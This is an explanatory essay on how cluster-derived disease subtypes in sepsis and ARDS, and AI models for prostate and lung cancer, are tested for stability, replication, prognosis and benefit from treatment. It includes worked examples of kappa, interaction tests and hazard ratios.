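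DeMerle, Kennedy and colleagues (2024), in *Identification of a hyperinflammatory sepsis phenotype using protein biomarker and clinical data*, applied this method to 20 variables from 543 patients in a sepsis trial. Two classes fitted the data better than one, and adding a third didn't improve the fit. The smaller class had 66 patients, and on average the model gave them a 90% probability of belonging to it. But a better fit doesn't prove that two kinds of patient exist. If most patients in a single population have low levels of an inflammatory protein and a few have very high levels, two classes can fit the data better than one. Taking logarithms, as DeMerle and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

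### Clusters need not be types

Suppose that sepsis patients differ only in severity, spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 100, and that their risk of death rises linearly from 0% to 40% along that scale. This population has no subtypes, but k-means set to find four clusters will still divide the scale at 25, 50 and 75. The death rates in the four clusters will be 5%, 15%, 25% and 35%.

With 10,000 patients, chance could not plausibly explain these differences. Any blood test that tracks severity would differ between the clusters too. The clusters would also look stable under resampling, because the cutoffs barely move from one random subset to the next, and patients with scores of 5 and 20 end up together every time. But patients with scores of 24 and 26, whose risks are 9.6% and 10.4%, fall into different clusters, while patients with scores of 1 and 24, whose risks are 0.4% and 9.6%, share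 one. Five clusters would look just as convincing, with death rates of 4%, 12%, 20%, 28% and 36%.

Suppose a second hospital admits only patients who score above 50. Dividing its patients into four clusters puts the cuts at 62.5, 75 and 87.5, so a patient with a score of 60 belongs to the second-highest group by the first hospital's cuts and to the lowest group by the second's. If each hospital standardises the scores against its own patients, the two sets of cuts match, but the lowest group then has a death rate of 5% in the first hospital and 22.5% in the second. Either way, a group label doesn't mean the same thing to a doctor at one hospital as at the other.

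John, Watson and colleagues (2020), in *M3C*, found the same weakness in real software. They simulated patients from a single population and ran consensus clustering with two to ten clusters. The usual measure of stability improved steadily as the number of clusters increased, so ten looked best. They proposed testing whether the clusters in real data are more stable than those found in simulated data with the same correlations between genes but only one true cluster.

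They applied this test to seven published datasets. In two of them, a lupus study and a study of small RNA molecules in breast cancer, the original researchers had reported seven subtypes, but John and colleagues found no significant evidence of any (the lowest p-values were 0.15 and 0.27). In the other five, their best number of clusters matched the published number only for glioblastoma, a brain tumour. A non-significant result doesn't prove that lupus has no subtypes, since the study may have been too small to find them. A significant result shows only that the data don't form a single bell-shaped cloud, which can also happen when patients are spread along a scale of severity without falling into subtypes.

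### SENECA's four subtypes

SENECA's four clusters, which Seymour and colleagues named α, β, γ and δ, had sharply different death rates. Later papers often quote the in-hospital death rates, which Yoon and colleagues label as 28-day mortality, so it helps to see the original numbers together.

| Subtype | Share of patients | Typical features | Died in hospital | Died within 28 days | Died within 28 days, 2013–2014 patients |
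|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 33% | Few abnormal results | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| β | 27% | Older, more chronic illness, poor kidney function | 5% | 13% | 11% |
| γ | 27% | Inflammation, fever, low albumin (a blood protein) | 15% | 24% | 9% |
| δ | 13% | Low blood pressure, liver damage, high lactate | 32% | 40% | 29% |

The hospital deaths refer to all 20,189 admissions, and the 28-day deaths in the fifth column to the 16,552 different people among them.

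Severity alone can't explain SENECA's clusters, even though their 28-day death rates of 5%, 13%, 24% and 40% look much like those in the imaginary severity example. The β patients had worse kidney function than the γ patients (a median creatinine of 2.3 against 1.2) but were about half as likely to die within 28 days. If the groups differed only in severity, the γ patients would have had worse kidney function too. Seymour and colleagues also found patients from all four subtypes at every level of a standard organ failure score. So sepsis patients differ in more than one way, but they could still be spread smoothly across several dimensions, without gaps between groups.

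Blood proteins not used for clustering gave some support for the subtypes. The researchers compared 27 proteins and similar markers across four other studies, and 23 differed between subtypes in at least one study. Interleukin-6, a signal that drives inflammation, was three to eight times higher in δ than in α. The researchers did not correct these comparisons for multiple testing. The comparisons also can't distinguish separate types from a continuum of severity, since sicker patients would be expected to have more inflammation in either case.

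Seymour and colleagues then clustered 43,086 later patients from the same 12 hospitals. They again found four clusters of similar size and character, but γ's 28-day death rate was now 9%, the same as α's. Only δ was still clearly more dangerous than the rest. In a study of pneumonia patients and in three drug or treatment trials, they assigned each patient to the nearest SENECA cluster centre instead of clustering again, and found all four subtypes in every study. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because every patient is nearest to some centre, and mildly ill patients from any hospital will be nearest to a centre for mild illness.

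### The replication in Stockholm, Oxford and Oslo

Yoon and colleagues ran a harder test on 48,246 hospital encounters in three European cities. They used SENECA's 29 variables (26 in Oslo, where three were unavailable), set the number of clusters at four and ran a new clustering on each city's patients. They gave each patient one label from the nearest SENECA cluster centre and another from the city's own clusters. Because cluster numbers are arbitrary, they paired each local cluster with the SENECA subtype it most resembled before comparing the labels.

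They measured agreement between the two labels with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two classifications agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they agree on every patient. If the four groups were of equal size, two unrelated classifications would agree on about 25% of patients. The study's lowest kappa, 0.32, would then mean agreement on about 49% of patients, and its highest, 0.40, would mean about 55%.

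Kappa depends on how sensibly the clusters are matched between the two classifications. The adjusted Rand index needs no matching, because it checks, for each pair of patients, whether the classifications agree on grouping them together or apart. Like kappa, it is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The study's indices ranged from 0.21 to 0.27. With four groups of equal size, this means that two patients grouped together by SENECA's centres are also together in the city's own clusters only 41–45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

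| | Stockholm | Oxford | Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital encounters | 30,865 | 15,575 | 1,806 |
| Cohen's kappa against SENECA | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Adjusted Rand index against SENECA | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Deaths in SENECA's α, β, γ, δ | 5%, 13%, 19%, 33% | 7%, 14%, 12%, 21% | 10%, 19%, 18%, 44% |

Mortality still differed between SENECA's subtypes and was highest in δ in all three cities. SENECA's cluster centres therefore separate sicker patients from healthier ones in Europe. But clustering European data by the same method doesn't produce the same groups. In both Stockholm and Oxford, one cluster consisted of younger patients with low blood-cell counts, a group SENECA did not describe. The pairing step matched it with γ, whose patients have fever and strong inflammation.

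Yoon and colleagues assigned Stockholm's patients to clusters using the cluster centres from Stockholm, Oxford, Oslo and SENECA. Agreement with Stockholm's own clusters varied, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.57 for Oxford, 0.32 for Oslo and 0.30 for SENECA. Only 41% of the patients received the same label from all four sets of centres.

### Why the groups changed

Missing data are one likely cause. In SENECA, 21 of the 29 variables were missing for more than 20% of patients, and 12 were missing for more than half. The corresponding counts were 13 variables in Stockholm, 8 in Oxford and 5 in Oslo. When most of a variable's values are estimates, the clusters partly reflect the formula that produced those estimates. The gaps also reflect doctors' decisions about which tests to order. Yoon and colleagues add that SENECA seems to have analyzed only one of its 11 copies of the data with the missing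 values filled in.

The tests that best identify γ, such as C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation), were among those most often missing in SENECA. Seymour and colleagues repeated the clustering without the variables that had the most missing values, and the results did not change substantially, which suggests that missing data do not fully explain the subtypes.

The replication also differed from the original in ways that could have lowered agreement. The European hospitals had no counts of immature neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, so Yoon and colleagues used the percentage of white blood cells that were neutrophils of any kind. Typical values are about 7% for immature neutrophils and above 80% for all neutrophils, and the two don't necessarily rise and fall together. Oslo's data covered only patients whom an emergency response team had seen. Because the researchers fixed the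 number of clusters at four, they couldn't learn whether three or six would have replicated better.

Timing probably matters too, because people come to hospital at different stages of sepsis and emergency departments differ in how long patients wait for their first tests. Kyriazopoulou and colleagues cite a study in which about 45% of patients changed subtype within six hours of arrival. A patient could therefore be classed as α in a hospital that tests early and δ in one that tests late.

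The subtypes also depend on which measurements are used. Zhang and colleagues report that nearly half of SENECA's patients moved to a different subtype once researchers added data on the microbes causing the infection. DeMerle and colleagues note that subtypes based on routine data, on proteins and on gene activity don't correspond to one another. If sepsis had four sharply separate forms, clustering the same patients on different measurements should mostly produce the same four groups. The simplest reading is that most patients lie on a continuum, perhaps with a distinct group at the severe end, and that clustering divides the continuum at a slightly different place in each hospital's data.

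### Two subtypes of respiratory distress

The better case for clustering comes from acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), in which inflamed lungs fill with fluid and the patient can't get enough oxygen. Between 30% and 40% of patients die in hospital. In 2014 the intensive-care researcher Carolyn Calfee and colleagues applied latent class analysis to two ARDS trials with 1,022 patients in all, and found two classes of patients in each trial. Patients in the hyperinflammatory class had higher levels of inflammatory proteins, more shock and more acidic blood than those in the hypoinflammatory class. *Clinical Phenotyping in Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* gives the 90-day death rates as 44% in the hyperinflammatory class and 23% in the hypoinflammatory class in one trial, and 51% and 19% in the other.

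Other researchers have since found the same two classes in new analyses, which did not reproduce SENECA's four. *Latent Class Analysis-Derived Subphenotypes are Generalizable to Observational Cohorts* lists five randomised trials with the same pattern and adds two groups of ordinary intensive-care patients, of 624 and 335 people. Two classes fitted best in both groups, and the hyperinflammatory class made up 26% and 37% of patients, respectively. Shao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Acute respiratory distress syndrome subphenotypes*, consider this the most reproducible way to divide ARDS.

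Several things may explain the better record. There are two groups instead of four, and the researchers measured inflammatory proteins directly, whereas SENECA inferred inflammation from whatever tests doctors had ordered. Trials also collect the same measurements from everyone at about the same time. But clustering routine data can still produce a different number of groups. *Advances in acute respiratory distress syndrome* describes a cluster analysis of 3,875 patients that found three subtypes.

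Critics doubt that the two classes are new. *ARDS Subphenotypes as a Guide to Therapy and Enrollment into Therapeutic Trials* argues that they mainly restate the severity of illness, which doctors have long known to predict death. The argument has some merit, since shock and acidic blood both help to define the hyperinflammatory class. Shao and colleagues note that the classes also appear in patients on ventilators who don't have ARDS, so they may be two states of the body's response to any critical illness rather than forms of ARDS. The classes also describe the blood better than the lungs. When researchers classified patients by proteins in lung fluid, the groups didn't match those from blood, and the difference in deaths between the lung-fluid groups (28% against 13%) could have been due to chance.

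The classes can still be useful, because a doctor can use a measure of inflammation without believing that it reveals a separate disease. But if the classes only divide a scale, a continuous score would keep more information than two labels, and doctors should set the cut-off where treatment decisions change.

### Tests for a subtype

Since k-means will return as many clusters as anyone asks for, a proposed subtype needs to pass further tests before it guides care.

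Clusters should be stable, meaning that researchers get nearly the same groups when they resample the patients, change the starting points or drop a few variables. The groups should also be more stable than those found in simulated data without clusters. Researchers should report stability for each cluster, because an average can hide a weak one. *Identification and Characterization of Sepsis Phenotypes in an Indian Cohort* (Edathadathil, Gutjahr and colleagues, 2026) clustered 1,009 patients into four groups and repeated the analysis on 1,000 resamples. It measured stability with the Jaccard index, which is the number of patients that two versions of a cluster share divided by the number in at least one of them. The index ranged from 0.50 to 0.90. The paper describes the clusters as stable, but the largest, with 389 patients, had an index of 0.50. If a cluster keeps its size, that means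 a third of its members change from one version to the next.

The strictest test of replication is to cluster new patients from other hospitals without using the original cluster centres, then compare each patient's new label with the one the original centres would assign. Comparing cluster averages is a weaker test because resemblances are too easy to find. Edathadathil and colleagues used a program that pairs each new cluster with one of SENECA's four subtypes, however poor the match. It paired one Indian cluster with α, SENECA's mildest subtype, though 32% of that cluster's patients died in hospital, against 2% of α patients in SENECA. Zhang and colleagues make reproducibility across populations part of their definition of a subphenotype, and by that standard SENECA's four don't yet qualify.

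To use a subtype, a doctor must be able to assign a new patient to it from measurements available in time to act. The ARDS researchers reduced their model to four variables: the inflammatory protein interleukin-8, bicarbonate, protein C (which limits clotting) and whether the patient needs drugs to maintain blood pressure. *Bedside identification of subphenotypes in acute respiratory failure (PHIND)* (2026) then tested rapid identification of the subtypes with a device near the bedside. Of 88 hyperinflammatory patients, 51% died within 60 days, compared with 28% of 398 hypoinflammatory patients.

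A subtype label should also last long enough to be useful and come with a measure of its uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues describe a study in which patients near the edge of a SENECA subtype were more likely to change subtype within 48 hours than those near its centre.

If every subtype should get the same treatment, subtyping gives a doctor only a prognosis, which a simple score may already provide. In one of the trials that Seymour and colleagues examined, death rates varied about as much across quarters of patients ranked by APACHE, an older severity score, as they did across the four subtypes.

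To see whether subtypes might matter for treatment, Seymour and colleagues simulated new versions of past trials by redrawing the patients with a different mix of subtypes. One was ProCESS, which had shown no benefit from early goal-directed therapy, a protocol for giving fluids and drugs to patients in septic shock. More than 60% of the simulated trials showed harm when half of the redrawn patients were δ, and 35% showed benefit when most were α. But the simulations reuse the same patients, so if the δ patients on the protocol did badly by chance, every simulated trial with more δ patients repeats that chance result. An interaction test, which checks whether a treatment's effect differs between groups, was significant only in ProCESS, one of the three trials.

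DeMerle and colleagues reanalysed ProCESS using their two classes. In the small inflamed class, 58% of patients on the protocol died in hospital within 60 days, against 23% with usual care. In the large class, the figures were 16% and 17%. The treatment effect did not vary this way with a severity score, which is a point in favour of the classes. But the small class had at most 66 patients in this comparison, and the p-value for the interaction was 0.05, rising to 0.13 by one year. The result is also not independent support for SENECA's, because both analyses used patients from ProCESS.

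Similar analyses of old ARDS trials suggest that steroids help hyperinflammatory patients and may harm the others. The pattern depends on the drug, and Zhang and colleagues found no consistent difference for rosuvastatin, a cholesterol drug that also dampens inflammation. Acharya and Yener cite a comparison of subgrouping methods across three ARDS trials in which no method consistently found differences in treatment effect, and the conclusions often changed with the algorithm or its random starting point. Shao and colleagues conclude that doctors can't yet prescribe by subtype.

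Researchers can test whether subtypes respond differently to a treatment by determining each patient's subtype first and then assigning treatment at random. ImmunoSep, a randomised sepsis trial, matched immune drugs to patients' immune states, though it defined those states by cut-offs in two blood measurements and not by clustering. For the ARDS classes, the ISRCTN trial registry's *Precision medicine Adaptive Network platform Trial in Hypoxaemic acutE respiratory failuRe* (2025) describes a trial that randomises patients after subtyping. Investigators classify each patient as hyperinflammatory or hypoinflammatory, then randomly assign simvastatin (a relative of rosuvastatin), the immune drug baricitinib or usual care. The trial was still recruiting in September 2026.

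## Prognosis and benefit from treatment

The ARDS investigators classify patients before randomising them because a label can identify the patients most likely to die without identifying those whom a drug will save. The first task takes a prognostic model, and the second takes a treatment-benefit marker, which is a measurement or score that separates patients by how much a treatment helps them. Medical papers usually call such a marker a "predictive biomarker". This often causes confusion because machine-learning engineers call any model that forecasts something predictive.

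One marker can indicate both prognosis and benefit from treatment. ASTRO's *First-of-its-kind genomic test predicts benefit from hormone therapy added to radiation* describes a trial in 295 men whose prostate cancer had come back after surgery. All had radiotherapy and six months of either the hormone drug apalutamide or a placebo, and a gene test sorted their tumours into types. Luminal B tumours grow faster than the other types, which means a worse prognosis, but they also respond strongly to hormone therapy.

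### When outlook alone can guide treatment

Suppose a drug cuts every patient's risk of death by a quarter. It lowers a 40% risk by 10 percentage points and a 10% risk by 2.5. As with the earlier drug with a hazard ratio of 0.5, the side effects may be worth it only for high-risk patients, and a doctor can identify them with a prognostic model alone.

Prostate cancer guidelines generally recommend hormone therapy more strongly for men in higher risk groups. Spratt and colleagues, who built Artera's hormone-therapy model, object that the risk groups don't predict who gets more relative benefit from it. If hormone therapy cuts every man's risk by the same proportion, the men with the worst outlook still gain the most in absolute terms, so the guidelines are defensible even if the objection is correct.

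Whether the imaginary drug "works better" in high-risk patients therefore depends on how one measures its effect.

| | High-risk patients | Low-risk patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths without the drug | 40% | 10% |
| Deaths with the drug | 30% | 7.5% |
| Ratio of the risks of death | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Difference in risk | 10 points | 2.5 points |
| Patients treated to prevent one death | 10 | 40 |
| Ratio of the odds of death | 0.64 | 0.73 |
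| Ratio of the chances of survival | 1.17 | 1.03 |

Comparing risk ratios will show the same effect in both groups, while logistic regression, which works with odds, will show a stronger effect in the high-risk group, given enough patients. Both analyses are correct. If two groups have different baseline risks and a drug has any effect, that effect can't be equal both as a ratio and as a difference. So a claim that a treatment's effect varies between patients is incomplete without the scale used to measure it. Doctors and patients need the difference in risk, because they have to weigh it against the absolute risk of side effects. Researchers often analyse ratios, which tend to vary less between populations.

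If a drug helps one group and does nothing for the other, or harms it, the scale doesn't matter, because every row of the table would show a difference. Most people have this situation in mind when they hear that a test can identify who will benefit.

### One significant subgroup and one that isn't

The most common mistake in looking for a difference in benefit between subgroups is to test the drug separately in each, find p = 0.01 in one and p = 0.30 in the other, and conclude that it works only in the first. The second subgroup may have had too few deaths to show an effect.

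Suppose a drug works equally well in everyone, and a trial is large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting its effect. If the researchers randomly split the patients into two equal groups, each group has about a 51% chance of showing a statistically significant effect. In about half of such trials, exactly one group will show one, even though the drug works equally well in both.

An interaction test compares the two effects directly. For hazard ratios, researchers usually work with logarithms:

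z = (ln HR₁ − ln HR₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

SE is the standard error, a measure of each estimate's uncertainty. A reader can calculate it from a published 95% confidence interval by subtracting the logarithm of the lower limit from the logarithm of the upper limit and dividing the difference by 3.92. If z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the p-value for the interaction is below 0.05.

If a drug's effect differs between two equal halves of a trial by as much as its overall effect, detecting that interaction takes about four times as many patients as detecting the overall effect. Few trials are that large, so real interactions often go undetected. Many reported interactions come from testing a long list of subgroups until one looked interesting. Artera's model avoids this problem because its developers fixed a single way of dividing the men before the test.

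### How Artera trained a model to estimate benefit

Hormone therapy for prostate cancer suppresses testosterone, which most of these tumours need to grow. It can cause hot flushes, loss of libido and erections, muscle loss, weight gain and brittle bones, and it may harm the heart and brain. Most men who have radiotherapy for cancer confined to the prostate never develop distant metastases (tumours elsewhere in the body), even without the drug. A test that identified the men who need it would spare the others these side effects.

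Esteva and colleagues' earlier model was prognostic. To predict benefit, a model has to estimate how a man's risk would differ with and without hormone therapy, but no man's record contains both outcomes. Spratt and colleagues used two trials run by the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group (RTOG). In RTOG 9910, every man had radiotherapy and either 16 or 36 weeks of hormone therapy. In RTOG 0126, every man had radiotherapy alone, at a lower or a higher dose. Together, the trials provided 974 men who had hormone therapy and 1,050 who did not. Spratt and colleagues left two other trials out of this step because those had enrolled mostly high-risk men and the model was meant for men at intermediate risk.

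The network was trained on 60% of the men and tuned on the other 40%. It learned from each man's image features, clinical data and treatment to produce a score called delta, which should be higher the more hormone therapy lowers a man's risk of distant metastasis. It doesn't use treatment as an input when scoring a new patient.

The weakness of this design is that the trial a man was in completely determined whether he got the drug. If a certain arrangement of glands was especially dangerous in RTOG 0126 because of the radiation dose or the kind of hospital that took part, the network would learn that the pattern is dangerous only in men who didn't have the drug, and would give men with that pattern a high delta score. Nothing in the training data could correct the error.

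To turn the score into a yes or no, the researchers set a cut-off at the 67th percentile of delta among the development patients, so that the top third counted as model-positive. They chose this cut-off because it gave the largest difference in treatment effect between the two groups in the tuning data and left both groups a reasonable size. A cut-off chosen this way will look too good in the data used to choose it, for the same reason that the best 50 of 20,000 genes do. The tuning results are therefore not evidence that the model works.

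The evidence comes from a third trial, RTOG 9408. Spratt and colleagues fixed the model's parameters and cut-off, then gave it to two biostatisticians whom they describe as independent, although both worked for Artera. RTOG 9408 randomly assigned men to radiotherapy with or without four months of hormone therapy, so the model-positive men who got the drug should resemble those who didn't. This avoids the problem in training. If the model had only learned the quirks of two trials, it would sort these men more or less at random, and the drug would seem to work about equally well in model-positive and model-negative men, unless the groups differed by chance.

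### The result in RTOG 9408

The test covered 1,594 men, half of whom were followed for more than 14.9 years.

| | Model-positive (543 men) | Model-negative (1,051 men) | All men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant metastasis within 15 years, radiotherapy alone | 14.4% | 7.4% | 9.8% |
| Distant metastasis within 15 years, with hormone therapy | 4.0% | 6.9% | 5.9% |
| Absolute benefit, in percentage points (95% interval) | 10.5 (5.4 to 15.5) | 0.5 (−2.8 to 3.7) | 3.9 |
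| Hazard ratio (95% interval) | 0.34 (0.19 to 0.63) | 0.92 (0.59 to 1.43) | 0.64 (0.45 to 0.90) |

The drug's effect was significant in the first group and not in the second, but that alone doesn't show that the effect differs between them. The interaction test for that difference can be worked out from the table. The hazard ratio among model-positive men was 0.37 times the one among model-negative men (0.34/0.92). The standard errors are about 0.31 and 0.23 on the log scale, which gives a z of about 2.6 and a p-value of about 0.009, close to the 0.01 that Spratt and colleagues reported. The 95% interval for the 0.37 runs from about 0.18 to 0.78, so the difference could be very large or fairly modest.

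The same four groups of men can also be compared the other way round, within each arm of the trial. Among men who had radiotherapy alone, the hazard of metastasis in model-positive men was 1.93 times that in model-negative men (interval 1.24 to 2.98). Among men who also had hormone therapy, it was 0.72 times as high (0.39 to 1.34). Dividing 0.72 by 1.93 gives 0.37 again. This has to happen, because both calculations combine the same four hazards:

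(positive with drug ÷ positive without) ÷ (negative with drug ÷ negative without)
= (positive with drug ÷ negative with drug) ÷ (positive without ÷ negative without)

The model is also prognostic, since model-positive men had nearly twice the risk of model-negative men without the drug. This accounts for part of their larger absolute benefit. If the trial's average hazard ratio of 0.64 had applied to everyone, hormone therapy would have lowered risk from 14.4% to about 9.5% in model-positive men, a reduction of 4.9 points, and from 7.4% to about 4.8% in model-negative men, a reduction of 2.6 points. Prognosis alone would therefore have produced a difference in benefit of about 2 points between the groups, while the observed difference was 10.

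The model also groups men differently from the standard risk grouping. PSA level, tumour stage and standard risk group were similar in model-positive and model-negative men. A Gleason score of 7 was slightly less common among the model-positive men (24% against 30%).

### How much the trial settles

The evidence that hormone therapy helps model-positive men is good. The claim that it does nothing for the others is weaker, and it is the one that matters for sparing men the side effects. Spratt and colleagues conclude that most men at intermediate risk "did not benefit" from hormone therapy. But the interval for model-negative men, 0.59 to 1.43, includes 0.64, the drug's average effect in the whole trial. On the absolute scale, the interval allows a gain of up to 3.7 points, or one man in 27 spared a metastasis. The figures for death from prostate cancer look less like zero: 5.3% of model-negative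 men died of it within 15 years with the drug and 6.5% without, a hazard ratio of 0.74 (0.45 to 1.22). In model-positive men, the figures were 2.6% and 12.7%. (These deaths aren't separate evidence for the interaction, since the researchers counted a death as due to prostate cancer if the man already had distant metastases.)

The difference in benefit was not statistically significant for the two broadest outcomes. The interaction p-value was 0.31 for metastasis-free survival, which counts a distant metastasis or a death from any cause, and 0.23 for overall survival. Spratt and colleagues point out that 78% of the deaths in the trial were not from prostate cancer, and that only 12% of the events in metastasis-free survival were metastases. The men's median age was 71 when they joined, which left plenty of time for deaths from heart disease and other illnesses.

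This explanation is fair, and a rough calculation supports it. If half the men in each group died within 15 years, and the drug prevented 10 deaths per 100 model-positive men and 1 per 100 model-negative men, matching the reductions in cancer deaths, the interaction test would be significant only about 40% of the time. So the null results don't refute the model. But a 71-year-old still doesn't know whether a positive result means that the drug will lengthen his life, which may be his main question. *Effects of Androgen Deprivation Therapy on Prostate Cancer Outcomes* (2023) cites earlier studies indicating that the benefit of short-term hormone therapy depends on competing risks, meaning the chance that another event, such as death from another illness, happens first. For example, a man with severe heart failure gains little from avoiding a metastasis twelve years away.

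The RTOG 9408 test was also less independent than it appears, because the team had already tested an earlier version of the model in that trial. Spratt, Sun and colleagues presented those results at a 2022 conference in *An AI-derived digital pathology-based biomarker*. They had trained the earlier version on outcomes from 3,935 men in four trials, and it labelled 39% of 1,719 men as positive. The hazard ratios were 0.33 for the positive men and 1.00 for the others, with an interaction p-value of 0.0021. The team then retrained the model on two trials and tested it in RTOG 9408 again. The main text of the 2023 paper does not mention the earlier test. The second result was weaker than the first, so nothing suggests that they adjusted the model to improve the result. Still, the two results come largely from the same men and the same metastases, so they count as one confirmation.

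### What has followed

The most useful further evidence would come from testing the locked model in a second trial that randomised men to radiotherapy with or without short-term hormone therapy. Most of the follow-up work reuses data from RTOG 9408 or addresses a different question.

*Cost-effectiveness of an artificial intelligence predictive model for guiding androgen deprivation therapy* simulates 71-year-old men and finds that treating only those who are model-positive saves $12,296 per man compared with following the guideline risk groups, and adds 0.01 years of healthy life, or about four days. The simulation takes its treatment effects from RTOG 9408, so any error in that trial carries over to these results. UroToday's *Development and validation of an AI-derived digital pathology-based biomarker* (2023) covers a companion model for choosing between short and long courses of androgen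 deprivation therapy, which was trained partly on RTOG 9408 and tested on RTOG 9202. That test supports the general method, but it can't confirm which men need a short course rather than none.

*Artificial Intelligence impact on decision-making regarding short-term ADT with prostate radiotherapy* (Wegener, Ng and colleagues, 2026) gives interim results on how the test affects doctors' decisions. Doctors may well change their plans whether or not the test's report is right. In August 2026 Artera enrolled the first patient in DIRECT-AI, a national registry meant to evaluate the test's clinical utility, according to Imaging Technology News' *First Patient Entrolled in DIRECT-AI Registry for Prostate Cancer Study* (2026). A registry doesn't assign treatment at random. If doctors follow the test, this one will include almost no model-positive men who go without hormone therapy and almost no model-negative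 men who take it, and the comparison that produced the interaction in RTOG 9408 requires both groups.

The Cancer Letter's *Decipher prostate test predicts benefit from adding hormone therapy to radiation* (2026) makes a similar claim for a rival gene test, Decipher, based on a retrospective analysis of a different randomised trial, RTOG 0815, in which men had radiotherapy at escalated doses. In that analysis, the test was prognostic and also identified men more likely to benefit from short-term hormone therapy. RTOG 0815 would be a natural place to test Artera's model a second time.

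Summaries of the research sometimes confuse its outcomes. *Biomarkers in prostate cancer*, by a working group of the German Society of Radiation Oncology, states that hormone therapy significantly improved metastasis-free survival in men with a positive model result. The 2023 paper's significant result was for distant metastasis, and metastasis-free survival was one of the two outcomes on which the groups' benefit did not differ. The product's authorisation is narrower than the research claim. According to *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology*, the FDA authorised it in July 2025 for prognostic risk.

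### Models built only on treated patients

Spratt and colleagues could run an interaction test because half the men in RTOG 9408 did not receive the drug. Many AI models meant to predict benefit are built from data in which every patient received the treatment. This is usually the case in lung cancer studies of who will respond to immunotherapy, drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. Only 20–30% of patients with metastatic disease get a lasting benefit, and the one approved test, which measures the protein PD-L1 in the tumour, predicts this poorly.

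Suppose a model scores patients who all received immunotherapy, and after two years 60% of those with high scores are alive, compared with 30% of those with low scores. The model predicts survival well, but these figures don't show how the drug affected survival in either group, because nobody knows how the same patients would have done without it.

| | Alive without the drug, high score | Alive without the drug, low score | Gain, high score | Gain, low score |
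|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score shows only outlook | 50% | 20% | 10 points | 10 points |
| Score shows only benefit | 30% | 30% | 30 points | 0 |
| Drug helps only low scorers | 60% | 10% | 0 | 20 points |

In the last row, a doctor who gave the drug only to high scorers would treat all the patients it can't help and none of those it can. Data from a million treated patients would give very precise estimates of the 60% and the 30%, but all three rows would still be possible.

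Data from only one arm of the Artera trial would have been misleading. A researcher who looked only at the hormone-treated men would have seen a ratio of 0.72 with an interval that includes 1, and might have dropped the model as useless. The same researcher would have called it a fairly good risk score after looking only at the men who did not receive the drug.

The largest recent example is the I3LUNG project, for which Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026, *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*) collected data on 2,396 patients with advanced lung cancer in six countries, all treated with immunotherapy, alone or with chemotherapy. Their main model uses nine routine variables: sex, smoking, general fitness, PD-L1, two blood measurements, and whether the cancer has spread to bone, liver or brain. It predicted two-year survival with an AUC of 0.74 in held-out patients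 from the training hospitals and 0.60 in patients from Chicago. PD-L1 alone had an AUC of 0.53 in the held-out patients for whom it was available.

These results are prognostic. Poor fitness and spread to bone, liver and brain had the most influence on the predictions of two-year survival, and doctors have long known that these shorten survival.

Prelaj and colleagues tried to address this problem by running the model on patients who had other treatments. The most relevant group was 208 people who had chemotherapy first. The version of the model trained on first-line immunotherapy patients ranked them by survival about as well as before, with an AUC of 0.72 at six months and 0.64 at two years, as one would expect of a prognostic model. But its AUC for predicting tumour response was only 0.58. The researchers take this, together with similar results in other groups, as a sign that the model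 may capture something specific to immunotherapy. They suggest that survival may have stayed predictable because these patients later had immunotherapy.

There are several reasons to doubt their interpretation. The main model's AUC for disease control, the response measure they emphasise, was 0.55 among the immunotherapy patients in Chicago, so it can be that low even when the drug stays the same. The 208 patients came from the part of the project that enrolled people at their second or later treatment, so anyone who died during chemotherapy was missing. Finally, an AUC measures how well a score ranks patients within one group. It falls if the patients are more alike, and it doesn't measure how much a treatment helped anyone.

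Tumour response has one advantage over survival as a measure of treatment benefit. Advanced lung tumours seldom shrink by themselves, so when one shrinks, a treatment has probably helped. Disease control is a looser measure because it also counts tumours that stayed about the same size, which a slow-growing tumour can do without treatment. Among the 863 training patients with disease control, 391 (45%) had stable disease. Of all the training patients, 42% had chemotherapy alongside immunotherapy, so the chemotherapy may be why some of their tumours shrank.

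Prelaj and colleagues also asked 20 doctors to forecast the outcomes of real patients with and without the model's help. With it, the doctors correctly identified 87% of the patients who had disease control, up from 72%, and their overall accuracy rose from 57% to 65%. The patients had already had immunotherapy, and the doctors were not asked to choose a treatment. Yet the researchers suggest that the model could help identify patients with high PD-L1 who can do without chemotherapy. Testing this requires comparing patients with the same score who had immunotherapy with and without chemotherapy.

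The claims in UChicago Medicine's press release, *AI tool successfully predicts outcomes of immunotherapy in lung cancer* (2026), are stronger than those in the study. The release quotes the senior researcher, Marina Garassino, promising patients "fewer missed opportunities for treatment benefit". It also gives an AUC of 0.88 for a version that adds scans and biopsy slides. This number comes from cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly train on part of the training data and test on the rest. Prelaj and colleagues report that the gains from adding images were not consistently repeated in the held-back patients or in Chicago.

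News coverage of smaller studies also sometimes confuses prognosis with benefit from treatment. In *Integrating radiomics and real-world data*, researchers combined lung scans with clinical records and claimed only that their model might help predict "the prognosis" of patients on immunotherapy. ESMO Daily Reporter's headline for what appears to be the same study was *Study supports radiomics in predicting immunotherapy effectiveness in advanced NSCLC*. The ASCO Post's *Metastatic NSCLC Deep Learning Pathomics Platform May Help Predict Response to Immunotherapy* describes software that reads biopsy slides to find the patients "most likely to benefit" by estimating their risk of a poor outcome. The researchers tested it on 797 treated patients, with 280 more for external validation. All 317 patients in *Integration of clinical, pathological, radiological, and transcriptomic data improves prediction*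 (2025) had also received immunotherapy as their first treatment.

These models can still be useful. A patient with a few months to live may want to know it, and prognosis can properly influence how much treatment to accept, by the argument about risk and absolute gain. But a low score is no reason to withhold immunotherapy unless researchers have shown that low scorers do no better with it than without it. Prelaj and colleagues plan a randomised trial. A quicker check may be possible, because earlier trials randomised lung cancer patients between immunotherapy and chemotherapy. If those trials recorded the nine facts, researchers could run the locked model on both arms and test for an interaction between score and treatment, as Artera's statisticians did with slides from a trial that had ended years before.

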